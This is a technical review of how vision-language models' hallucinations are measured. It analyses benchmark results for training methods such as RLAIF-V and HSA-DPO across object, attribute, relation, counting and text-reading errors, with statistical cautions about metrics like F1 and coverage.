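Choosing a model by its object rate alone can mean picking one with more flawed answers. In one variant, the team put random cropping back, and the share of answers with an object error fell from 21.9% to 18.5%, but the share with a position error rose from 7.5% to 13.7% and the share with any error rose from 55.5% to 59.6%. More position errors are plausible because a cropped image may no longer match the positions described in its text. The differences amount to between five and nine answers, so they may be partly due to chance.

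GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, is another example. Human labelers found object errors in 22.6% of its answers, about the same as for RLHF-V, but they found errors of any kind in only 45.9%, compared with 55.5% for RLHF-V. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's errors were more concentrated. The worst 46% of its flawed answers contained three quarters of its errors, while for RLHF-V it took the worst 65%. A model can therefore have fewer flawed answers without having fewer errors in total, so both numbers are worth asking for.

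### Results by kind of question

*RLAIF-V* reports scores by kind of question, but no human labels by kind of error. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, RefoMB, with 120 images and three instructions for each. GPT-4 judges whether the tested model's answer or GPT-4V's has fewer hallucinations, using a human-corrected description of the image that averages 706 words. The trustworthiness win rate is the share of these comparisons that the tested model wins, and the published scores are consistent with counting a tie as half a win. A score of 50 means the model is level with GPT-4V. A human annotator agreed with 96 of 100 sampled verdicts.

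The names of the categories are easy to misread:

- Fine-grained perception means recognizing details such as characters, objects and the color, material or shape of an object.
- Text reading, which the benchmark calls optical character recognition, covers text and formulas in the image.
- Relation reasoning means inferring how parts of the image are related. This includes spatial positions but also relationships between people, as in a question about whether three pedestrians are a family.
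- Attribute reasoning means inferring such things as style, the function of an object or a person's identity. Color does not belong here.

The table gives the trustworthiness win rates on the test split, which has 261 instructions.

| Category | Instructions | LLaVA 1.5 7B, before and after | OmniLMM 12B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained perception | 61 | 50.0 → 59.8 | 54.1 → 65.6 |
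| Text reading | 28 | 33.9 → 37.5 | 33.9 → 32.1 |
| Relation reasoning | 38 | 36.8 → 39.5 | 35.5 → 56.6 |
| Attribute reasoning | 32 | 42.2 → 35.9 | 48.4 → 55.7 |
| All eight categories | 261 | 36.8 → 44.4 | 45.4 → 54.8 |

Text reading barely changed. With 28 text instructions, each is worth 3.6 points, so LLaVA's gain equals one loss turned into a win, and OmniLMM's drop equals one win turned into a tie. Chance alone could move such a score by about 17 points in either direction. Adding the 11 text instructions from the benchmark's development split, LLaVA went from about 11 wins to 13 out of 39, and OmniLMM stayed at about 12. There may have been a small improvement, but the data don't show one, even though the training prompts included questions about text.

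Both models improved on fine-grained perception, one by six instructions and the other by seven. This category covers objects as well as their colors and materials, so the gain could come from objects alone.

The largest change was OmniLMM's gain of 21 points in relation reasoning, or eight instructions. Its score on the 14 relation instructions in the development split also rose, from 33.3 to 57.1, so the gain is probably not due to chance. LLaVA gained only one instruction on the test split. It lost two instructions in attribute reasoning, but its score in that category rose on the development split, so there is no good reason to think that training did harm there.

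Even a reliable gain in one category would be hard to interpret, because each category is a type of question rather than a type of error, and GPT-4 counts every hallucination in an answer. If a model stops adding an invented umbrella to its answer about the three pedestrians, its relation score can rise even though it describes relationships no more accurately.

RefoMB also has an overall win rate, for which GPT-4 judges both helpfulness and accuracy. LLaVA's overall win rate rose by only 2.7 points, from 15.5 to 18.2, while its trustworthiness rate rose by 7.6 points. OmniLMM's two rates rose by about 9.4 points each. LLaVA's answers therefore became more accurate but not much more helpful in GPT-4's judgment, possibly because the trained model gives less information.

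### Fewer errors by saying less

A model can lower its error rate by leaving things out. Suppose an answer makes 10 statements and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

If the model makes only 8 statements, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.9^{8} \approx 57\%$. The share of flawed answers has fallen by eight percentage points, but each statement is as likely to be wrong as before.

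On these assumptions, LLaVA would have to drop 47% of its statements to get from 67.1% to RLAIF-V's 44.5% without any gain in accuracy, whatever the error chance per statement. But the later parts of an answer are more likely to contain errors. Peng and colleagues found that models mention fewer real objects and more invented ones toward the end of a description. Suppose the first eight statements each have a 7.5% chance of being wrong and the last two a 20% chance, which still averages 10%. Dropping the last two then lowers the share of flawed answers from 66% to 46%, almost the whole improvement. RLAIF-V balances answer lengths in its training pairs, which makes heavy shortening less likely but doesn't rule it out.

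An experiment in *RLHF-V* shows the effect in reverse. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their trained model on 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V. It then mentioned about 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of answers with an object error rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. If the risk of error per object had stayed the same, the extra mentions alone would have raised the share to about 36%, so they could account for more than half of the rise.

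AMBER includes a coverage score based on annotators' lists of the visible objects in 1,004 images, including background objects such as the floor. When Wang and colleagues cut descriptions off at different points, the longer ones had higher coverage and were also more likely to contain an invented object.

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports coverage for several trained models. The paper's method, HSA-DPO, uses one model to find false sentences and rate their severity, and another to rewrite them. It then penalizes answers with severe errors more heavily. Xiao, Huang and colleagues also used ordinary DPO to train on the same pairs of original and rewritten answers. POVID creates the worse answer in each training pair by inserting false statements and distorting images, and Silkie uses GPT-4V's ratings of answers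 from 12 models.

| Model | Coverage | Answers with an invented object | Invented objects per 100 real ones in the images (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 51.0% | 36.4% | 4.3 |
| with POVID | 49.5% | 31.1% | 3.9 |
| with DPO | 47.8% | 15.5% | 1.4 |
| with HSA-DPO | 47.3% | 13.4% | 1.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 53.2% | 31.0% | 3.8 |
| with Silkie | 55.8% | 29.0% | 3.2 |
| with DPO | 53.2% | 19.7% | 2.1 |
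| with HSA-DPO | 52.4% | 19.0% | 2.0 |

The last column combines coverage with AMBER's version of $\text{CHAIR}_I$. LLaVA 1.5 had a $\text{CHAIR}_I$ score of 7.8%, so it mentioned about 4.3 invented objects for every 51.0 real ones. The column's values are approximate because they pool all mentions, while AMBER computes each score per image and then averages, as Compagnoni and colleagues explain.

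For every 100 real objects in the images, HSA-DPO removed about 3.3 invented objects from LLaVA's descriptions and 3.7 real ones. Dropping objects at random would have removed about 12 real ones for each invented one. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling real objects from invented ones, and the omission of real objects was a side effect. It is unclear which size of LLaVA was trained. The baseline matches Wang and colleagues' figures for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, but the share of real objects mentioned would also fall by about four points with the larger version.

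Training can also reduce object errors without increasing omissions. With ordinary DPO, Qwen-VL-Chat made far fewer object errors at the same coverage. Silkie's coverage rose, though its object errors fell only slightly. RLHF-V had the lowest coverage of the models Xiao and colleagues compared, at 46.1%, but without a figure for Muffin, its base model, it is unclear whether training lowered it.

Many papers don't report coverage. *PruneHal* (2025), which tries to reduce hallucinations without retraining, uses only AMBER's three other measures, as do Peng and colleagues. When a paper omits coverage, the average number of objects per answer is a rough substitute. Papers also still usually emphasize object rates. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026), for instance, emphasizes its Object HalBench results and a fall in AMBER's share of flawed answers from 39.9% under ordinary DPO to 16.1% under its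 own method.

But coverage counts only objects, so it doesn't show when a model mentions every object but leaves out the details. For the earlier photograph of three dogs and a bus, "Two brown dogs sit to the left of a red bus marked 42" and "Dogs sit near a bus" have the same coverage. The first caption has five errors and the second has none, but the model that wrote the second may be no better at recognizing colors or counting.

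Counting the correct details as well as the errors solves this problem, as it does in an audit of training pairs. In a hypothetical example, 100 descriptions state 200 colors before training, 40 of them wrong, and 100 colors after training, 20 of them wrong. The number of color errors has halved, but one color in five is still wrong, and the descriptions contain 80 fewer correct colors. A test that asks direct questions, such as "What color is the bus?", avoids the problem if it counts a refusal as a failure.

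## Test attributes, relations and counts separately

With direct questions, a benchmark can score each kind of error separately. AMBER has a description task that measures invented objects and coverage, and a second part with more than 14,000 yes/no questions. The questions fall into three types, one of which has three subtypes. The examples below are about the photograph of three black dogs sitting beside a blue bus. The right answer to each is "no", but AMBER also includes questions whose right answer is "yes".

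| AMBER type | Example | Kind of error it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there a bench? | Object |
| Attribute: state | Is the bus red? | Attribute |
| Attribute: number | Are there two dogs? | Counting |
| Attribute: action | Are the dogs running? | Attribute or relation |
| Relation | Are the dogs touching the bus? | Relation |

AMBER's attribute category includes numbers and actions, so a paper that reports only an overall attribute score mixes counting with color. Readers need the subtype scores to assess either one.

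### A higher score may only mean more "no" answers

A model can do better on yes/no questions in two ways. It can get better at telling true statements from false ones, or it can change how much evidence it needs before it says yes. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of sensitivity called d-prime:

$$d' = z(\text{share of true statements accepted}) - z(\text{share of false statements accepted})$$

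The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A model that accepts true and false statements equally often has a $d'$ of 0. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of true and false statements:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes to true statements | 90% | 80% |
| Says yes to false statements | 50% | 30% |
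| Accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| $d'$ | 1.28 | 1.37 |

Accuracy rises by five points, but sensitivity hardly changes. At its original sensitivity, the model would have reached 74% accuracy with the best possible threshold, so about four of the five points could come from answering "no" more often.

AMBER's scoring makes this problem worse. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, explain that AMBER's F1 score concerns the questions whose right answer is "no". AMBER's F1 combines the share of the model's "no" answers that are right with the share of false statements that it rejects. If $A$ is the accuracy and $N$ is the share of all questions that the model correctly answers "no", then

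$$F_1 = \frac{2N}{2N + (1-A)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

Correct "yes" answers make up the rest of the accuracy, $A - N$, so readers can calculate the split between correct "yes" and "no" answers from the two published scores. The table gives this split for the AMBER scores that Yu and colleagues report in *RLAIF-V*. The last two columns are shares of all questions.

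| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Correct "no" | Correct "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 73.5 | 77.7 | 46% | 27% |
| with RLAIF-V | 76.8 | 84.5 | 63% | 14% |
| OmniLMM 12B | 86.5 | 89.5 | 58% | 29% |
| with RLAIF-V | 88.0 | 90.9 | 60% | 28% |

Training halved the number of true statements that LLaVA accepted. The model answered "no" much more often after training, so its 6.8-point gain in F1 is not clearly an improvement.

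To estimate $d'$, we also need the share of questions whose right answer is "no". It must be between 65% and 69%, because the paper's other scores show that one model answered "no" correctly on 65% of all questions and another answered "yes" correctly on 31%. If the share is two-thirds, LLaVA accepted about 82% of the true statements before training and 41% after it, while the share of false statements it rejected rose from 69% to 95%. Its $d'$ was about 1.4 both times. OmniLMM's rose slightly, from 2.2 to 2.3. These figures are rough because they pool all question types, but they give no reason to think that LLaVA got better at telling true statements from false ones.

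Two-thirds of the answers are "no", so a model that always answers "no" would have an accuracy of 67% and an F1 of 80. That F1 is higher than the untrained LLaVA's.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues saw the same shift with UE-DPO, their version of DPO that gives more weight to words the model has trouble connecting to the image. Training LLaVA 1.5 7B this way on RLHF-V's human corrections raised its accuracy from 71.7 to 79.1 and its F1 from 74.3 to 85.7. By the same calculation, its correct "yes" answers fell from 31% to 16% of all questions. They describe the trained model as more cautious and less likely to answer "yes". With RLAIF-V's larger set of AI-labeled pairs, accuracy reached 81.7 and the share of correct "yes" answers was 20%, so broader data seems to limit the problem.

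The formula can also reveal misprints. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer model, the same paper lists an accuracy of 90.0 and an F1 of 86.0 before training, and 85.1 and 89.5 after UE-DPO. The first pair would require correct "yes" answers on 59% of all questions, but "yes" is the correct answer to only about a third. The two numbers are probably swapped, in which case training lowered both scores slightly.

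A stricter threshold can be useful: someone who would rather miss a real detail than read a false one may prefer the trained LLaVA. But this is a different kind of improvement from better recognition of colors or positions, and the model now denies some true statements that it used to accept.

### An average can hide a loss on attributes

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINER*, tested OmniLMM again with and without RLAIF-V training and reported AMBER accuracy for each type.

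| AMBER accuracy | OmniLMM 12B | With RLAIF-V | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 85.6 | 86.1 | +0.5 |
| Attribute | 94.2 | 90.2 | −4.0 |
| Relation | 80.7 | 85.7 | +5.0 |
| Overall | 86.9 | 87.4 | +0.5 |

The overall score barely changed because errors on relation questions fell by about a quarter while errors on attribute questions rose from 5.8% to 9.8%. Without results for each attribute subtype, it is impossible to tell whether the added errors involved states, numbers or actions.

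These figures need some caution because at least some of them must come from a different run or a different way of scoring. For OmniLMM, RLAIF-V, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, the overall score is within 0.1 points of the plain average of the three types. But for both InternVL-3.5 models, it is several points above that average. The 8B version scores 88.2 overall but no higher than 88.0 on any of the three types, so no average of those scores could produce the overall figure.

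The existence row is also surprising, because the same training had cut OmniLMM's object hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 77% yet hardly helped the model answer questions about whether an object was present. Xiao, Kim and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly on two other yes/no tests of objects, from 88.0 to 87.7 on POPE and from 79.0 to 76.3 on DASH, which uses images chosen to provoke false "yes" answers.

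The way RLAIF-V works may explain this. OmniLMM was its own labeler, so the feedback consisted of its own answers to yes/no questions. Training could make its descriptions match those answers, but could not provide better ones. If so, self-labeling can reduce errors in descriptions only to the extent that the model already answers correctly when asked directly. Errors that the model makes even then, such as miscounting, would need a different labeler.

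*FINER*'s benchmark asks questions in pairs so that a model can't score well by habitually answering yes or no. For example, one question asks whether the image contains a cat and a door frame, and the other asks about a cat and a pillar. Each question has five possible answers, most of which also name what the image contains instead. The model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing scores 4% and always saying yes scores zero. On one of the two image collections, the trained OmniLMM scored 62.2% on questions about several objects, 39.6% on attributes and 19.2% on relations. The comparison doesn't include untrained OmniLMM, so these scores show where the trained model is weak but not what training changed. In a small study, people scored over 90% on each kind of question.

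RLHF-V scored 1.6% on the relation questions, less than guessing would give, which suggests that it strongly prefers one answer. But pairing does not entirely remove the effect of the threshold. In the hypothetical example above, the share of pairs with two right answers would rise from 45% to 56% if the two answers were independent, but moving the threshold alone could raise it to 55%. Paired scores mainly catch models that strongly favor one answer, so the two underlying rates are still worth asking for.

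RLAIF-V training also lowered OmniLMM's score on NaturalBench from 26.9 to 19.4. On this test, a model gets credit for a group of related questions only if it answers all of them correctly. A stronger tendency to favor one answer could cause such a drop, but the result alone doesn't establish that it did.

### HSA-DPO puts invented objects first

HSA-DPO, which greatly reduced invented objects at a small cost in coverage, is one of the few feedback methods whose developers reported results for each AMBER subtype. Its feedback covers objects, attributes and relations, so its results show what happens when the labeler can detect several kinds of error but treats them as unequally important. Xiao, Huang and colleagues built it in these steps:

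1. They had the model write detailed descriptions of Visual Genome images and answer harder questions that call for reasoning.
2. GPT-4 checked the descriptions sentence by sentence against Visual Genome's notes, and GPT-4V checked the other answers against the images. For each false sentence, they recorded the type of error (object, attribute or relationship), a severity from 1 to 3, and reasons for both.
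3. The team trained an open model on these labels to detect errors by itself.
4. The detector marked the errors in new answers, and a second model rewrote the answers to remove them. Each rewritten answer became the better one in a pair, and the original became the worse one.
5. They trained the model on the pairs with a version of DPO that takes severity into account.

A severity of 1 means a minor detail, 2 a noticeable error that leaves the scene understandable, and 3 an error or invention that changes the scene fundamentally. The paper gives the reason for the scale openly: an invented object should have priority over a wrong color. In the notation used earlier, the loss for one pair is

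$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - S\,s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $S$ is the average severity over all the sentences of the worse answer, with 0 for each correct sentence. Suppose an answer has five sentences, one of them false. If the false sentence invents a bench and has severity 3, $S$ is 0.6. If it only gets a color wrong and has severity 1, $S$ is 0.2. At the start of training, the loss pushes the answer with the bench down three times as hard as the one with the wrong color.

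The weighting weakens the training signal on colors without removing it, because $S$ multiplies only the worse answer. The push toward the corrected answer is equally strong in both cases, and that answer contains the right color if the rewriter identified it correctly.

The weighting also had only a modest effect on the object rate. On Object HalBench, 46.3% of LLaVA 1.5's answers had an invented object before training, 6.7% after ordinary DPO on the same pairs and 5.3% after HSA-DPO. (The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 76.3%, but a drop from 46.3% to 5.3% is a reduction of 89%.) The detector had a much larger effect. When the team left it out and the second model rewrote answers without being told what was wrong, the rate was 42.1%.

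The detector was better at finding errors than at identifying their type. On passages that people had labeled, it correctly judged whether there was an error 87.3% of the time and correctly classified the passages by type 74.3% of the time. GPT-4V, given two examples, scored 63.3% and 40.6%, respectively.

### Why relations improved least

HSA-DPO improved LLaVA 1.5's F1 score on every type of yes/no question in AMBER. Scores improved most on existence and number questions, and little on relation and action questions. Xiao, Huang and colleagues count number questions as tests of object errors and action questions as tests of relation errors, so they interpret the results as a larger improvement on objects than on relations.

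But F1 on AMBER rises when a model answers "no" more often, and the researchers compare the types only by F1. On POPE's hardest questions, HSA-DPO raised F1 only from 84.5 to 84.9. POPE has as many true statements as false ones and calculates F1 on "yes" answers, so a model gains little by answering "no" more often. The large gain on AMBER's existence questions may therefore have come partly from the model answering "no" more often, and the same could be true of the gain on numbers.

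The by-type comparison also leaves out ordinary DPO, so it can't show whether the severity weighting limited the gains on attributes or relations, or whether those gains would have been just as small without it.

Xiao, Huang and colleagues suggest that the result on relations is weak because the training pairs contain few relation errors and because relations are harder to correct. Other data can partly test both explanations.

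A quarter of the human corrections in *RLHF-V* concerned positions or actions, so relation errors aren't rare in model answers generally. If HSA-DPO's pairs contain few relation errors, LLaVA may make fewer of them than Muffin does, or the detector may miss many. More data would help only in the first case. Counting the relation errors in a sample of the original answers, as in the audit described earlier, would show which explanation is right.

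Xiao, Kim and colleagues ran a better test with FINER-Tuning, a method that supplies plenty of relation examples. A language model took true phrases from human-written captions and changed one detail in each, such as a car's yellow bumper to a chrome one. The team turned the true and false phrases into questions about objects, attributes and relations, each with a right and a wrong answer, and trained models on them with DPO. For InternVL-3.5-14B, scores on the FINER benchmark rose by 5.5 points on objects, 10.8 on attributes and 24.2 on relations, so relations can improve the most when training includes enough examples of them.

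However, the benchmark's questions closely resemble the training questions. On CRPE, an independent test of relations, the same model gained only 1.8 points, from 67.2 to 69.0. An older model, LLaVA 1.6 7B, gained 20 points on AMBER's relation questions after FINER-Tuning but lost half a point on CRPE. Scarce data probably explains part of HSA-DPO's weak result, but adding data mostly taught these models to handle one style of question.

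There is fairly direct evidence that relations are harder for models than objects. In *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four models about objects and actions in the same 1,500 images. Accuracy was above 90% on objects and about 15 points lower on actions. Cluttered or blurry pictures can't explain the gap, since the images were the same. But lower accuracy also leaves more room to improve, so the difficulty of relations explains a small gain from feedback training only if the feedback lacks what the model needs to do better.

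### Do gains on objects reach relations?

RLAIF-V's effect on relation errors depends on the test. OmniLMM gained five points on AMBER's relation questions and, as already described, did much better on RefoMB's relation reasoning. Xiao, Kim and colleagues report that its CRPE score rose only from 51.7 to 52.2. Even that gain may have nothing to do with relations, because CRPE's relation score combines questions about the subject of a relation, its object and the relation itself. A model could raise the total by recognizing the subjects and objects better. *FINER* breaks the score down for four models, and all four did worst on the relation itself, scoring 6 to 13 points below their next-lowest part.

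These results don't show whether training that reduces invented objects generally reduces other errors too. RLAIF-V's feedback also included claims about relations, so even a solid improvement on relations would not show that training on objects carried over to them.

Methods that adjust a model's output without training offer a cleaner test of whether reducing object errors also reduces other errors, because some were designed only to prevent object errors. Qin and colleagues tested three such methods on questions about actions. One of them, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), compares the model's predictions for the original image with those for a distorted copy, and favors words that depend on the original. With LLaVA 1.5 7B, VCD raised accuracy on each of POPE's three sets of object questions by 0.4 to 1.3 points. But on real photographs from MMRel, a benchmark of relations, it lowered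 accuracy on actions from 71.1% to 64.7%.

The full results are less one-sided. The researchers tested the three methods on five models, using two sets of images from MMRel, two kinds of question from the R-Bench benchmark, and AMBER's relation questions.

| Test | Comparisons in which accuracy rose |
|---|---|
| MMRel, real photographs | 4 of 15 |
| MMRel, generated images | 4 of 15 |
| R-Bench, image-level questions | 3 of 15 |
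| R-Bench, instance-level questions | 12 of 15 |
| AMBER, relation questions | 9 of 15 |

Accuracy rose in 32 of 75 cases and fell in the other 43. Object-focused correction helped with some relation questions and hurt with others, and testing only on the instance-level questions from R-Bench would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing on MMRel. The results show that a method can make a model better at saying which objects are present but worse at saying what they are doing. None of these methods is feedback training, so the results can only suggest what DPO on object errors would do.

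Qin and colleagues trace action errors to a lack of attention to the image. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, image tokens (the units that represent the picture) made up 87.8% of the input. Beyond the first two layers, they received only 4% to 16% of the attention, the weight the model gives each part of its input. The same reliance on language may cause invented objects, which gives some reason to expect that training to reduce invented objects would also reduce action errors.

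The method changes the verb in a question, for instance from "hold a surfboard" to "ride a surfboard", and finds the parts of the model whose attention shifts most. It then increases attention to the image regions that those parts pick out, such as hands. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, accuracy on actions in MMRel's real photographs rose from 71.1% to 78.1%. Although the method was aimed at relations, accuracy on objects also rose slightly, from 87.1% to 88.6% on POPE's easiest questions.

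Positions remained much harder than actions. On MMRel's position questions about real photographs, the same model's score rose from 50.3% to 54.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing if "yes" and "no" were equally common. A single relation score can hide this difference, just as a single attribute score can hide differences between attributes, so actions and positions should have separate scores.

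### Why counting may be slow to improve

A model can correct an invented object by leaving it out, but it has to count to correct a wrong number. If the better answer in a training pair replaces "two dogs" with "dogs", the model learns to avoid numbers. If the better answer has "three dogs" instead, the model learns that three was right for that image, but the pair doesn't show it how to find and separate the dogs.

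Feedback on counts is also less reliable. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4V misjudged the existence and number of objects so often that they didn't let it judge answers from the images in RefoMB. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and a current model may well be a better labeler, but reused feedback from that period will still contain counting errors.

MMHal-Bench scores suggest that counting lags behind as models improve in other ways. The figures below, from the appendix of *RLAIF-V*, are averages on a 0–6 scale, where an answer scoring below 3 counts as hallucinated. None of the models were trained with RLAIF-V.

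| Model | Attributes | Relations | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| Muffin | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 3.83 | 2.17 | 1.75 |
| OmniLMM | 4.92 | 3.42 | 2.42 |

From the first model to the last, the attribute score rises by more than four points and the counting score by less than one. The counting score does not keep pace with the attribute score in any of these models. Each category has so few questions that the exact values mean little, but the difference between the two columns is large.

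The cause may lie partly in the image features. In *Attention Guided Alignment in Efficient Vision-Language Models*, Mahajan, Le and colleagues (2025) studied small models whose vision encoders learned by matching whole images to captions. They argue that such features lack fine spatial detail and that ordinary training on the next word doesn't restore it. In one of their examples, the small model MobileVLM-V2 counts three cats in an image of a single cat looking at its reflection. They train the model's attention to match object outlines supplied by a separate segmentation model. Preference pairs don't contain such outlines. Their analysis measures how well image and text features match, not counting accuracy, so it makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

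The before-and-after results on counting are mixed. Most of RLHF-V's improvement came before the feedback training, and oDPO's counting score hardly changed, but HSA-DPO's number score was among its most improved.

HSA-DPO's result is the most promising of these, but the model may not have learned to count. The feedback had no label for counting errors, so when a description included an extra person, the labelers had to classify the error as another type, most likely an invented object. Training on such pairs would teach the model not to add people, which corrects only counts that are too high. Answering "no" more often would also raise F1, since the model can reject a wrong number without knowing the right one.

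A good counting test can tell these explanations apart:

- Ask "How many dogs are there?" and require a number. A model can't improve its score on this question by saying no more often.
- Record whether each wrong answer is too high or too low. If training only stopped the model from adding objects, the high answers will become rarer and the low ones won't.
- Report results by the true number. Telling one dog from two is much easier than telling seven from eight, and a test with mostly small numbers can make a model look like a good counter.
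- In yes/no questions, use wrong numbers close to the right one. A model that sees only "a few dogs" can reject ten but not four.

The test also needs enough questions. If about half the answers are right and the errors before and after training are independent, distinguishing a five-point gain from chance at the usual 95% level takes roughly 770 questions. Using the same questions before and after training usually lowers that number, because many answers stay the same. MMHal-Bench has 12 counting questions, which is still far too few.

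## Test the reading of text in images

AMBER and POPE have no questions about text in images, so text errors need a separate test. In a typical text error, the model replaces the printed characters with a more likely word. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the misspelling "prbolem", which a vision-language model will often copy as "problem".

A model can correct an object error, such as an invented bench, by leaving the object out. If it misreads a real sign, leaving out the text also removes what the user wanted to know. A labeler that lists objects gives "a bus marked 24" and "a bus marked 42" the same score, just as it does a red bus and a blue one. A labeler that checks claims has to read the number correctly itself.

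### Why models misread clear text

Two things should decide between a printed string and a likelier word: how well each fits the letter shapes, and how probable each is in that place. For an ideal reader they multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{likelier word}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{printed string}\mid\text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{shapes}\mid\text{likelier word})}{P(\text{shapes}\mid\text{printed string})}\times\frac{P(\text{likelier word}\mid\text{scene})}{P(\text{printed string}\mid\text{scene})}$$

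*When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) describes a sign reading "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the scene makes "dolphin" 1,000 times likelier than the misspelling, but the sharp letters fit the misspelling 10,000 times better. Overall, the misspelling is then 10 times likelier. If blur reduces the 10,000 to 100, "dolphin" becomes 10 times likelier instead. This calculation correctly predicts that vision-language models misread more when the letters are unclear or the scene suggests a word, although the models don't carry it out themselves.

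It also predicts more errors when the ordinary spelling is much more probable than the printed one. Cheng and colleagues measured this difference in probability with a small language model that never saw the images. Vision-language models returned the ordinary spelling 20% of the time in the fifth of images with the smallest difference and 38% of the time in the fifth with the largest. The correlation across all images was only 0.26, so word probability explains a small part of the variation.

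A model can override characters that are fully visible or fill in characters that are hidden. Lee and colleagues separate these two failures, which are easy to confuse. To study the first, they built FaithC4, a set of 1,455 rendered pages in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters on each page by shuffling the inner letters of words or replacing letters with random ones or look-alikes, and kept everything legible.

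Two traditional optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which read character by character, never restored the original spelling of a shuffled English word. Among vision-language models, Gemini-3-Flash restored it in 0% of the shuffled words it got wrong, Qwen3.5-4B in 27% and olmOCR-2-7B, which specializes in documents, in 59%. The paper describes these figures as shares of all altered words, but that can't be right for olmOCR. Shuffling affected 7.3% of the words, so restoring 59% of those would have raised the word error rate by about 4.3 points, but it rose by only 3.4.

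The alterations also caused mistakes elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B misread unaltered words 7.3 times as often on altered pages as on clean pages. A test that scores only the altered words would miss these errors.

### Feedback training barely moved the reading scores

*FINER* provides the most direct before-and-after evidence. In it, Xiao, Kim and colleagues ran two reading tests on models with and without feedback training. TextVQA has questions about text in photographs, and ChartQA has questions about charts.

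| Model | Training | TextVQA | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniLMM 12B | RLAIF-V | 64.5 → 64.5 | 24.2 → 25.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | FINER-Tuning | 63.7 → 63.9 | 54.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | FINER-Tuning | 84.9 → 85.1 | 87.0 → 86.4 |
| InternVL-3.5 8B | FINER-Tuning | 77.8 → 77.9 | 86.7 → 86.7 |
| InternVL-3.5 14B | FINER-Tuning | 77.2 → 77.2 | 86.4 → 86.8 |

RLAIF-V cut OmniLMM's rate of invented objects by 77%, but its TextVQA score did not change. That is surprising because Yu and colleagues included TextVQA questions among the training prompts, and their labeler could reject a claim about text as easily as one about an object. Neither RLAIF-V model clearly improved in RefoMB's small text category either.

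One likely reason is again self-labeling, because a model that misreads a sign when answering will probably accept the same misreading when checking. Answer length may also matter, since a long description gives the labeler many claims to compare, while a TextVQA answer is often a single word. If the model gives the same word each time, right or wrong, the answers tie and produce no training pair.

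FINER-Tuning, which trains models on objects, attributes and relations, changed TextVQA scores by at most 0.2 points for any of the four models. Training the models to reject false descriptions did not make them noticeably better at answering questions about text in images.

### What a flat accuracy score can hide

Xiao, Kim and colleagues chose these tests to check that training hadn't made the models refuse answerable questions or lose existing skills. Flat scores suggest that it hadn't. They are weaker evidence about invented readings, because TextVQA measures only whether an answer is right.

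Suppose a model gets 645 of 1,000 questions right both before and after training. Before training, 300 of its mistakes are invented readings and 55 are admissions that it can't read the text. After training, 200 are invented readings and 155 are admissions. Accuracy stays at 64.5%, even though the model invents a third fewer readings.

TextVQA scores do rise when models read better. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, used a model's attention to find the part of the image relevant to a question, then stretched the image to enlarge that part. LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 49.3 to 58.1, and Qwen-VL's from 81.0 to 84.7. OmniLMM, at 64.5, also had plenty of room to improve. Its flat score is therefore fairly good evidence that RLAIF-V did not turn many wrong readings into right ones, though some may have become refusals.

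A model can also answer correctly by guessing. If a sign reads "MOTEL", the model can infer the word from the building without reading the letters. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Semantics Mislead Vision* that TextVQA consists mostly of clear, meaningful words, so it can overstate how well models read the letters. Two models in their comparison, Monkey and Molmo-D, scored 67.6 and 67.5 on TextVQA, but 34.2 and 24.7 on a test with many meaningless strings.

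### TextHalu-Bench removes the easy guesses

TextHalu-Bench tests how well models read text in images. Liu and colleagues built it from seven public collections of photographs, including street scenes, license plates and industrial parts. They selected 1,730 samples, favoring isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings, which are hard to guess. Some of the text is also partly covered, low in contrast or set in unusual type.

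The benchmark has two tasks. In spotting, the model lists all the words in the image, and each word must match exactly except for capitalization. In understanding, it picks the right reading from up to four choices. The wrong choices include look-alikes (such as a zero in place of the letter O), more likely words, and other text from the same photograph. The overall score averages F1, which penalizes both missed and invented words, over the two tasks. People scored 96.8, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 45.3.

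Small or blurred letters also cause ordinary misreadings, so not all low scores come from guessing. Liu and colleagues tested for guessing directly by editing a sign from "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL", and models still answered "MOTEL". At each layer of two models, they also compared the probability of the wrong text with that of the right text, and measured how much attention the layer gave to the region containing the text. Layers that gave the text more attention favored the wrong answer less, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.80.

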